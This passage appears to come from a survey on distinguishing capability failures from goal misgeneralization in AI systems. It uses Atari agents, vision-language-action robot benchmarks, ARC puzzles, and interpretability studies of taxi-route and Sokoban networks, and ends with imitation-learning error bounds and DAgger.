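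A model can pass this test and still get the answer wrong if it wasn't trying, so only failures while trying count against an ability. For example, Harding and Sharadin argue that using human ratings to train a model not to produce hate speech changes how often it tries to produce it, but hardly changes how well it would do if it tried. This training alters the parameters little compared with earlier training, further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it.

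The two-part test is too weak, because a model that multiplied the numbers would also pass it. The product changes when 24 replaces 23 and stays the same when the question is reworded. To rule out multiplication, the evaluator has to find a change that affects the sum and the product differently. Changing the question to 24 + 33, for example, leaves the sum at 57 but raises the product from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin's definition avoids this problem because it requires a comparison with rival explanations, but an evaluator can only rule out the rivals they think of.

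Different accounts of what a model is trying to do can fit the same behaviour. A model whose sums are always one too high may be trying to add and making a consistent mistake, or it may be computing x + y + 1 without error. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour can't always settle such questions and suggest examining the network's internal workings. The example also shows that their definition doesn't provide an independent way to distinguish incompetence from pursuing the wrong goal, since one has to know what the model is trying to do before using its failures as evidence about its abilities.

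An older objection, which concerns systems that can't try, comes from the long debate over free will. As *Are Abilities Dispositions?* explains, some philosophers argue that people can act otherwise even if determinism is true, because this ability depends only on what they would have done had things been different. Critics reply that a person might be certain to succeed if they tried and yet be incapable of trying. More recent versions of the view treat abilities as dispositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a fragile thing is disposed to break when struck. Similarly, an able person is disposed to succeed when they try. According to *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017), this approach has some of the same problems as the earlier view.

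For a language model, the objection would apply if training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt it. The model would seem to have lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional has a definite truth value. If it does, they can fall back on an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, which says that a model can do X if some action, either X or something else, is practically available to it and trying that action would typically result in X. They measure availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that amount to the action, so an action is unavailable if that probability is zero.

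Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A pianist in a room without a piano still has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability to play in that situation. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such text, but the filter "masks" it, so the model as deployed lacks the specific ability. Someone can also have a specific ability without the general one. Kevin could work without trouble for an auctioneer who only showed him vases he had memorised.

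### Learning it quickly

Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it succeed. Tuning can mean rewording the prompt or training the model on a small amount of data. This definition, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021) and call provisional, avoids the notion of trying.

The argument behind the definition seems to go like this. A network can contain a skill that its behaviour doesn't show. It takes a lot of training to build a complex skill and much less to redirect one that already exists. So if a little tuning produces the behaviour, most of the skill must have been there beforehand. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

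r = (cost of tuning the model to do the task) / (cost of learning the task from scratch)

A model is capable if r is small. The definition doesn't specify how small r must be, or whether r measures examples, computation or some other resource.

The weak step is inferring that a policy already has a competence because it can learn it quickly. A French speaker can learn Italian far faster than someone with no language at all, but she doesn't speak Italian on the first day. She has related skills and a talent for learning. A large language model is in the same position for nearly every task that involves text, because learning such a task from scratch would include learning to read. Suppose somebody invents a card game and teaches it to the model with fifty examples. That is a tiny fraction of the examples needed to learn the game from scratch, so the model counts as having been capable of the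 game before it was invented.

A better baseline than learning from scratch would be the amount of training the same model needs to learn another invented game of similar difficulty. If the model learned the game of interest much faster than that, it probably already had some specific skill at it. For Shah and colleagues' purpose, the looser definition may be good enough. They want to pick out agents that could have achieved the intended goal but pursued another one, and an agent that needs only a little more training to succeed is close to that.

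Their agent with the flipped view is harder to classify. They call it a failure of capability, but the agent might need only a small adjustment to cope with an upside-down image, since it could keep what it knows about getting round obstacles. In that case r would be small, and the agent would count as capable in the setting where it got stuck. This still wouldn't be goal misgeneralization, because the agent was not achieving anything else.

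The distinction between general and specific abilities resolves this. The agent plausibly kept its general ability to navigate but lost the specific ability to navigate with its view flipped. Many failures under distribution shift could be of this kind. We can call them competence failures only if "inability" means the inability of the agent, as it was at the time, in the conditions it actually faced, and if we treat the effect of further tuning separately.

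### An agent that nobody can instruct

The agent in CoinRun receives an image and returns a move, so nobody can ask it to fetch the coin. A language model, by contrast, will often try something because a user asks. Harding and Sharadin developed a test of whether a language model is trying to do something, and left agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning to future work.

One can still apply the test by changing the level. Moving the coin matters to the task of fetching it, but the standard agent runs to the right-hand wall almost regardless of where the coin is. Its runs are therefore not directed at the coin, even on the training levels, where it usually gets it, so an evaluator would have to discard nearly all of them. Taken literally, the definition might then credit the agent with the ability to fetch the coin, since it can't fail while trying if it never tries. Harding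 and Sharadin guard against this by advising caution whenever a model tries on only a narrow range of instances, so it is sensible to conclude that the runs don't show whether the agent could fetch the coin.

The answer is clearer under the amendment about available actions. Running right is available to the agent, and it leads to the coin whenever the coin is on the way. On levels where the coin is off that route, nothing the agent is at all likely to do will reach it, so the agent lacks the ability there. Under the quick-tuning definition, however, the agent probably counts as capable.

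The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. The amended analysis describes the agent as it is, which someone needs to know before relying on it. The quick-tuning definition predicts how easily someone could repair it. Neither describes an agent that can fetch the coin but chooses not to, although the phrase "pursues the wrong goal" may suggest one.

The test of trying also works better on smaller skills, because situations in the game can require them. If an agent jumps when an enemy is in its path but not when the enemy is gone, whatever the colour of the background, then its jump is directed at avoiding the enemy, and an evaluator can count how often it succeeds. The agent that visits coloured spheres has something like a channel for instructions, since an evaluator can make it take many different routes by programming the partner it follows.

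Another option is to leave trying out of the definition. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning roughly that one ability can show itself in many ways and circumstances. They want to compare systems as different as robot swarms and medical image classifiers, most of which can't be instructed in words. But the definition then needs another way to handle lucky successes. For example, an agent that always runs to the right is disposed to reach any coin on its route, but that doesn't mean it is able to look for coins.

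### A right answer in the wrong format

Hu and Frank (2024) tested language models' grasp of grammar in two ways. In one, they showed the model a pair of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply with 1 or 2 for the better one. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, without asking it a question. Comparing probabilities often gave better results.

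A model resembles the anxious student if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability but replies with the wrong number when asked which sentence is grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that the question adds an "auxiliary task demand", a requirement that lowers performance but is unrelated to the ability being tested. Judging grammar explicitly is a different skill from following it. Chomsky made the same point about people, whose reports about their own language may be wrong.

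Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports this reading. They take the model to be the network that produces the probabilities, so an evaluator may read the probabilities directly. The test of trying also applies. The preference for "has" should reverse if "all children" replaces "every child", but not if "slept" replaces "studied". The quick-tuning definition leads to the same conclusion, provided a few worked examples are enough to teach the model to answer with a number.

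But people don't usually rely on a bare network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model plus a harness, which is the code that writes its prompts, processes its answers and calls its tools. Mahran notes that an evaluator may draw the boundary around either the bare model or the whole deployed system. If the harness reads only the 1 or the 2, the system lacks the specific ability to pick the grammatical sentence, even if the network inside it has the general one. For an agent, producing the right format is often part of the task. An agent that has to query a database and can't write a valid query has failed at its task, even if the probabilities inside it are sensible.

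Evaluators risk excusing any failure by calling some part of the task auxiliary. A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide which parts of a task are auxiliary. Language models did well on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged the alphabet, found that performance dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

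Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle such cases by looking at causes. A demand is auxiliary for a system if the failure comes from parts that don't contribute to the system's successes in normal circumstances. This is a good principle, but applying it requires fairly detailed knowledge of how the system works. It also doesn't settle the analogy puzzles, because people have to keep track of positions in the new alphabet too, and one could reasonably regard that as part of solving the puzzle.

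The more generous measure can also credit a model with a competence it lacks. A model might prefer "child has" to "child have" merely because the words appear together more often. A test of grammar therefore needs sentences in which the neighbouring words favour the wrong verb, such as "the child near the gates has".

### Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it a little further on examples of a particular task. If the model then succeeds, it either had the skill already or has just learned it. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, because it changes the parameters, and that it differs from ordinary training only in degree. On their view, the new model's success is at most indirect evidence about the old one. For Shah and colleagues, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough for it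 to succeed, so the question of whether it "really" had the skill beforehand hardly arises.

The question is worth keeping because some cases have clear answers. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of steps before it answers. Their test sentence describes someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The extra steps can't have taught the model anything, since its parameters and the question stayed the same, but it needed them to reach the right answer, much as Chomsky's reader may need a pencil.

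Further training can also reveal a skill that a network already has. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a network that was learning modular addition, addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. They found that the network had formed a general method of adding while answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering with its results on new sums. Its scores on new sums improved when later training removed the memorised answers, so someone who saw only the scores would have thought the network learned to add later than it did.

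Retraining can also teach something new. Many image classifiers rely on texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues made a training set in which texture didn't help, and networks trained on it learned to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape all along, but their training had never required it. This is reasonable as a claim about what that kind of network can learn. It doesn't show that a particular classifier trained on ordinary photographs could already sort by shape, because the new training may have taught that ability.

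When a network's internal workings don't show whether tuning taught the model something or brought out a competence it already had, it helps to compare the tuning data with what the model gained. Suppose a developer tunes a model on a hundred chemistry questions and it then correctly answers thousands of others, about facts that the hundred didn't mention. The tuning can't have supplied those facts, so it must have changed something more general, such as how readily the model answers or what kind of answer it tries to give. If the model improves only on questions close to the hundred, the tuning more likely taught it the answers. Another check is to give the same tuning to a comparable model that is known to lack the facts. If that model improves just as much, the tuning probably taught both models.

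These checks work less well for rules than for facts, because a few examples can teach a short rule. Gopher output a request for the value of 6 before it would compute 6 + 2. A handful of examples without unknown variables might well have fixed this, either by teaching the rule "if nothing is unknown, just answer" or by bringing out a rule it already had. The results would fit both explanations. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computation needed for tuning could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. For a skill this small, that amount would be more useful to know than whether the skill was already there.

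## Whether there was a stable skill to fail at

A high score doesn't show what a policy has learned. It may have learned a general skill, which works wherever the task is possible. It may have learned a collection of shortcuts, cues or rules that give right answers in training without the skill the task was meant to require. Or it may have learned a limited skill, which uses the relevant information sensibly but fails outside a certain range of conditions.

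These hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the task:

| | Easier version | Irrelevant change | New combination of familiar parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Score holds or rises | Score holds | Score falls only as far as errors on the parts add up |
| Shortcuts | Score falls if the change removes a cue, however easy the task becomes | Score falls if the policy relied on what changed | Usually fails, since no learned response fits |
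| Limited skill | Score holds or rises within the range | Score falls as the change gets larger | Works if the combination stays within the range |

Interpreting the last column takes some arithmetic. If a robot succeeds at each of two steps 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a general skill should let it complete both steps about 81 percent of the time. A drop from 90 percent on each step to 80 percent on both would therefore not be evidence against a general skill, but a drop to zero would be.

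The predictions also overlap, because a policy that uses shortcuts may get worse gradually as its cues become less reliable, and a limited skill may stop working abruptly at the edge of its range. The most informative tests involve removing one particular cue or inspecting the network's internals.

A policy that fails in a new situation may never have had the skill it seems to have lost. For example, if a robot has memorised one arm movement and somebody moves the cup, it makes the same movement as always. Its training score was misleading from the start. This is still a competence failure in the broad sense, although that term, like "capability generalization failure", suggests that the robot was competent before. Whether the skill was limited or missing affects how to fix the policy. It may be possible to extend a limited skill, but a policy built on shortcuts has to learn the skill for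 the first time, usually from data in which the shortcuts no longer work.

### Atari games made easier

Reinforcement learning agents that see only the screen can outscore people on all the Atari console games in the standard benchmark. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether such agents could play easier versions of the games. They made these versions by overwriting parts of the console's memory while the game ran. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and had no practice on the easier ones.

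Their clearest case is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. In the easier version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents were trained with two standard methods, DQN and PPO. The DQN agent beat the normal opponent by 19 points but lost to the easier one by 15. The PPO agent won by 18 and lost by 15. An agent that watched the ball should have done at least as well as before. The change removed one cue and made the game no harder, so this is strong evidence that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

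The results for Freeway are messier. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The PPO agent scored 31 in the original game and 39 when the cars stood still at the edge of the screen, but only about 8 in another version with stationary cars. An agent trained with IMPALA, which used a more complex network, scored 33, 11 and 35 in the same three versions. An agent with a general skill at crossing roads should score well whenever the cars are stationary. Each agent did well with only one of the two arrangements of stationary cars, so its success probably depended on details of how the traffic looked.

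To check that the altered games were easier than the originals, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played that game and an altered version of it for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. The agents' scores mostly fell sharply, and even IMPALA's fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents as learners, because people start with relevant knowledge, such as what a road is, but it shows that the altered games are easy for a player who understands them.

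Colour changes are harder to interpret. In Boxing, every agent won comfortably in the original game and narrowly lost when its own boxer was red. In Breakout, the PPO agent scored 391 normally and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The agent may have been skilled at intercepting the ball but unable to recognise it in the new colour. Colour changes hardly affected agents that received a description of the objects instead of raw pixels, which supports this reading. But most of those agents still did much worse when the gameplay changed, so poor object recognition can't be the whole problem.

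A gradual decline in performance doesn't show that an agent has a limited skill either. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one pixel, the DQN agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. With a three-pixel shift, it fell to 475. It would be strange to call this a skill that works within a range of two or three pixels.

An earlier paper on the same tool, *HackAtari* (2024), treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning as the same thing as goal misgeneralization. The Pong agent is a reason to distinguish the two. As far as anyone can tell, it was still trying to return the ball and lost because it had a bad way of finding it. The agents that played Kangaroo are closer to having the wrong goal. In that game, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. When the monkeys and their coconuts were removed, the PPO agent's score fell from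 13,525 to zero, although people's scores rose. Blüml and colleagues think the agents had learned to put fighting before rescue. The reward is partly responsible, since the game also gives points for punching the monkeys.

### Robots that reach for the old position

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Developers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the objects moved too little to notice. They therefore tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with larger changes.

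OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored above 90 percent on LIBERO, but their performance nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target had moved by more than about 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4. The arm typically went to where the object had been in training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached out and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish, it made almost the same movement as before.

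Another test combined familiar tasks in a new way. A model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other. A model with a general skill should have succeeded at least sometimes, so this result favours shortcuts, or a skill limited to single steps.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. UniVLA succeeded in 95.2 percent of the original tasks, 80.0 percent with a new background and 4.3 percent with the camera moved. The background result is the better test of whether a model ignores irrelevant details. Moving the camera changes the relation between the image and the movement the arm has to make, so even a sound but limited skill could fail. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved.

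These models evidently used camera images to guide the arm rather than just replaying a recording, even though they were bad at finding an object in an unexpected place. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of tasks.

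Instructions mattered much less. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved training, did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one, presumably because the scene alone showed which task to do. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, the models tended to fetch the soup. This could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition if a little tuning would get the model to fetch the sauce. An arm that closes its gripper on empty air can't meet that definition, because it achieves nothing.

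Newer models do much better on these tests. The best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded in 66.4 percent of tasks with a moved camera and 50.3 percent with the robot starting in a different pose. *E0.5* (2026) reports 84.37 and 83.74 percent on those two tests for a model with no extra training on the altered tasks, and 88.78 percent across all 10,030 altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes another model that reached 87.8 percent, but its method did not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

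The pattern of scores can be more revealing than the average. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares π0.5 with a model that reasons before it acts, after training both on LIBERO:

| Change in LIBERO-PRO | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Different task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects swap positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
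| Objects look different | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 scores nearly perfectly when the old movement still works and very low when it doesn't, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. The reasoning model is less reliable on the changes that π0.5 handles well, but its scores vary much less. That looks more like a fairly general skill that often fails. The skill isn't fully general, though, since changing the robot's starting pose in LIBERO-Plus lowered the reasoning model's score by 36.5 points.

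*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three levels of severity. Success rates of 79 to 97 percent in undisturbed tasks fell to averages of 40 to 63 percent. Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67.0 percent of its normal success rate at the mild level, 35.6 percent at the medium level and 0.5 percent at the strong level. This is the decline we would expect from a limited skill. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at all three levels, so even the strongly blurred images still contained enough information to do the tasks.

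When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to OpenVLA-OFT's instruction, the model kept only 0.5 percent of its normal success rate, even at the mildest level. It kept about two thirds when the instruction was reworded, vague or misspelt. The collapse is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the model ignores language. Perhaps the text can disrupt its movements without telling it much about which object to fetch. Five of the other models kept 60 to 73 percent under the same mild distraction, so the collapse is particular to how OpenVLA-OFT and one similar case process instructions.

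Steady declines are common among the newer models. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) succeeded in 90.5 percent of LIBERO-Plus tasks at the lowest level of difficulty and 56.3 percent at the highest. Training also affects how quickly performance declines. *RageVLA* (2026) randomized every object's position and orientation during training, so that what an object was no longer predicted where it was. The resulting policy's performance declined far more slowly than π0.5's as objects moved away from their usual places. Removing a coincidental pattern from the training data helped the policy learn what its designers wanted, as moving the coins did in CoinRun.

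### Comparing answers with stated rules

Researchers can also ask a language model how it got its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

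The models could receive a puzzle as an image or as text in which a number stood for each colour. In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule, which was to return the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. But the numbers are arbitrary, so changing which number stands for which colour could make the rule fail, while a person looking for the middle colour would not be affected.

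With text, a moderate amount of reasoning and the ability to run code, o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 percent that people got from images. But Beger and colleagues also classified the rules by hand. About 27 percent of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. Accuracy therefore overstated how often the models had grasped the idea the puzzle was meant to test.

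The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of these rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how well the models had grasped the rules. Even when it could run code, o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles. Gemini's figures were 5.8 and 23.5 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could recognise a rule and still fail to produce the answer. This is a competence failure in reading the image or drawing the result, and some of the skill at abstraction was intact.

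These conclusions assume that the stated rules are a fair guide to how the models worked. The grid matched the rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, which supports this, though a model could also find an answer first and then make up a rule to fit it. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55 percent of them. For many puzzles, then, it would be wrong to say that a model either has the intended skill or uses a shortcut, because it may do different things on different attempts.

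### A model that loses its place on the map

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its own account. Doing so has changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment that Vafa, Chen and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language-model networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns, and tested whether the networks had learned the street map.

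The best network chose legal turns about 99 percent of the time. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw a street map on which all its routes were possible, adding a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map included streets with physically impossible orientations. To rule out the possibility that the network knew the streets but made occasional mistakes, they also added random errors to correct routes and compared the map those produced with the network's. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true map.

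*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, used a different test, which gave a trained model a small amount of data about a new but related task and examined how it extrapolated. For example, a model that had learned Newton's laws from the orbits of planets should quickly learn to predict the forces on the planets. The paper found that models could predict their training data well without extrapolating as the true laws would suggest. This test resembles the quick-tuning definition of ability, but it usefully requires the new task to depend on the same underlying structure. A failure shows that the model doesn't readily use that structure for the new task, though it may still use it for the old one.

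Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then found a good map inside the best taxi network. From the network's internal activity, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity so that it registered a different intersection from the one the taxi had reached. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right at the substituted intersection, whereas it never chose that turn without the edit.

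They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. Identifying possible turns and choosing which way to go are evidently separate abilities in this network, and one can fail without the other.

Such a network produced impossible streets because it had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It has to store 4,516 intersections in a limited space, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's current position weakens, a different intersection can become more active, and the network may output a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of those in training and 5.4 percent of those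 in Vafa and colleagues' test.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal should help, and it did. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In a harder test that repeatedly forced the taxi onto detours, the share of routes that reached the destination rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of the routes in that test still failed, so losing track of its position was probably not the network's only problem.

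Vafa and colleagues' conclusion does seem right for some of their other networks. Their best network was trained on random routes. In one trained only on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 12.7 percent of intersections, and that network completed none of the detours. It encoded the destination's direction but nothing like a full map, perhaps because shortest routes give little information about the streets they don't use.

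### A planner whose plans fade

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible, and success requires planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game on 10-by-10 boards through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being programmed to plan.

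Its memory consists of 96 layers called channels, each laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these hold plans. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high value on a square means that the network plans to push a box right when it gets there. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. It marks a few possible moves next to each box and each target.
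2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, which lets another path take over.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 planning channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Changing the values in the channels for moving boxes made the agent take a different action, which the researchers had chosen, 86.3 percent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of structure in four more networks they trained separately.

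The network nevertheless failed on some large boards, solving a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 but not beyond. The channels showed that the values representing a plan got weaker with each square, so a long path faded before it reached the other end. On a 10 by 10 board, the network had never needed to keep such a long plan going. The scores alone could not have shown whether it failed for this reason or because it had memorised patterns from small boards.

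This explanation suggested a repair that needed no further training. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It failed on larger levels for the same reason as before, and larger multipliers could trap the plan in a loop. The network's final layer only fits a 10 by 10 board, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small component that reads the next move from the channels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the planning part of the network had a skill with a limited range than it is of what the original agent could do.

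Even this skill includes something like a shortcut. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but only because a short path tends to join up first. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly finished plans that each needed two more squares, it chose a route of 13 squares over one of 7. It also sometimes changed its plan when the agent's position shifted by a single square, and they could not explain why.

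### Which hypothesis each result supports

Researchers have replaced many of the systems in these experiments, so some results say little about current models:

| System | Best-supported hypothesis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agents | Shortcuts, most clearly in Pong | Older methods; newer agents that learn a model of the game went untested |
| Robot models of 2025 | Mostly shortcuts based on position, with some real use of vision | Superseded on these tests |
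| Robot models of 2026 | Limited skill, with some abrupt failures | Recent |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on puzzles | A mixture with text; partly hidden skill with images | Superseded |
| Taxi network, random routes | Limited skill | Built for research |
| Taxi network, shortest routes | Partial cues without a full map | Built for research |
| Sokoban network | Limited skill | Built for research |

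None of these results is evidence of a fully general skill. What a policy learned seems to depend heavily on how varied its training was. Training on random routes gave the taxi network a map that training on shortest routes did not, and randomly placed objects made a robot policy less dependent on position. To find out whether a policy has a skill that could fail, a developer might start by checking whether its training data ever required one.

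## How a real skill breaks down

A policy can learn a real skill and still fail when conditions differ from those in training, when small errors build up over a long task, or when an opponent searches for situations that the policy handles badly.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a robot has learned to pick ripe tomatoes under white light. Under yellow lamps, it may leave ripe ones on the plant because they no longer look red enough. Only its observations have changed, and the same arm movements would still pick the fruit.

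Changed dynamics, where the same action has a different effect, can be harder to notice. A self-driving car trained on dry roads may brake at its usual distance on ice and slide into the junction. The icy road can look much like a dry one, so a policy that reacts only to the current image will brake as usual. A policy with some memory could do better, because it could use information about how little the car slowed when it last braked.

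A policy can also reach a state that it never visited in training, although its sensors and the physics are unchanged. If the human driver in the training recordings always kept to the middle of the lane, the policy has no example of steering back from the verge. A gust of wind or a small steering error by the policy could take the car there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner's first mistake may lead to observations quite unlike those in the demonstrations. The policy can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even on the road where it trained.

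These failures need different remedies. Training in more varied lighting would help the tomato picker, and practice on ice would help the braking car. The car on the verge needs examples of recovery.

Language-model agents face similar changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks and general assistant tasks such as web research. They changed data formats and the names in tool interfaces, which mainly alters what an agent observes. They made tools fail with 20 percent probability, which alters how the world responds. They also reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

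Most models lost little of their normal success rate when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request hurt some models much more than others, and the newest models handled it only modestly better. This is odd, because a model that can recover from a failed database call can presumably also recognize that "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" are the same request. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the tool changes that agents face in practice.

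### How an imitator's errors add up

Suppose an expert performs a task of T steps without error, and an imitator learns from recordings of the expert. In the states the expert visits, the imitator picks a wrong action with probability e on average. If the imitator could return to the expert's path after every mistake, its expected number of bad steps would be about eT. But it may not have learned how to return, because the recordings contain only states that the expert reached.

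Ross and colleagues give a bound for this situation. The reasoning assumes the worst about what follows a mistake:

1. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the chances of a wrong action at each step, measured in the states where the expert would be. Their average is e, so they add up to eT.
2. Until its first mistake, the imitator stays on the expert's path. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t.
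3. That mistake can spoil the current step and every later one, which costs at most T.
4. The expected cost is therefore at most e₁T + e₂T + … + e_T·T = eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. It also can't be improved without further assumptions. An imitator that always goes wrong at the first step, never recovers, and would be perfect everywhere else on the expert's path has an average error rate of exactly 0.01 and a cost of 100.

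In a more typical, less extreme case, an imitator that has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers spends an average of about 37 out of 100 steps off course. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter tasks. The same imitator averages 0.53 steps off course in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With a 1 percent error rate, it makes one mistake per 100 items if it is always given the correct previous item, but about 29 if it has to use its own previous prediction.

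Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record where it ends up.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

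In the driving example, the learner drifts onto the verge, the expert supplies the steering that would bring it back, and the next policy trains on that correction.

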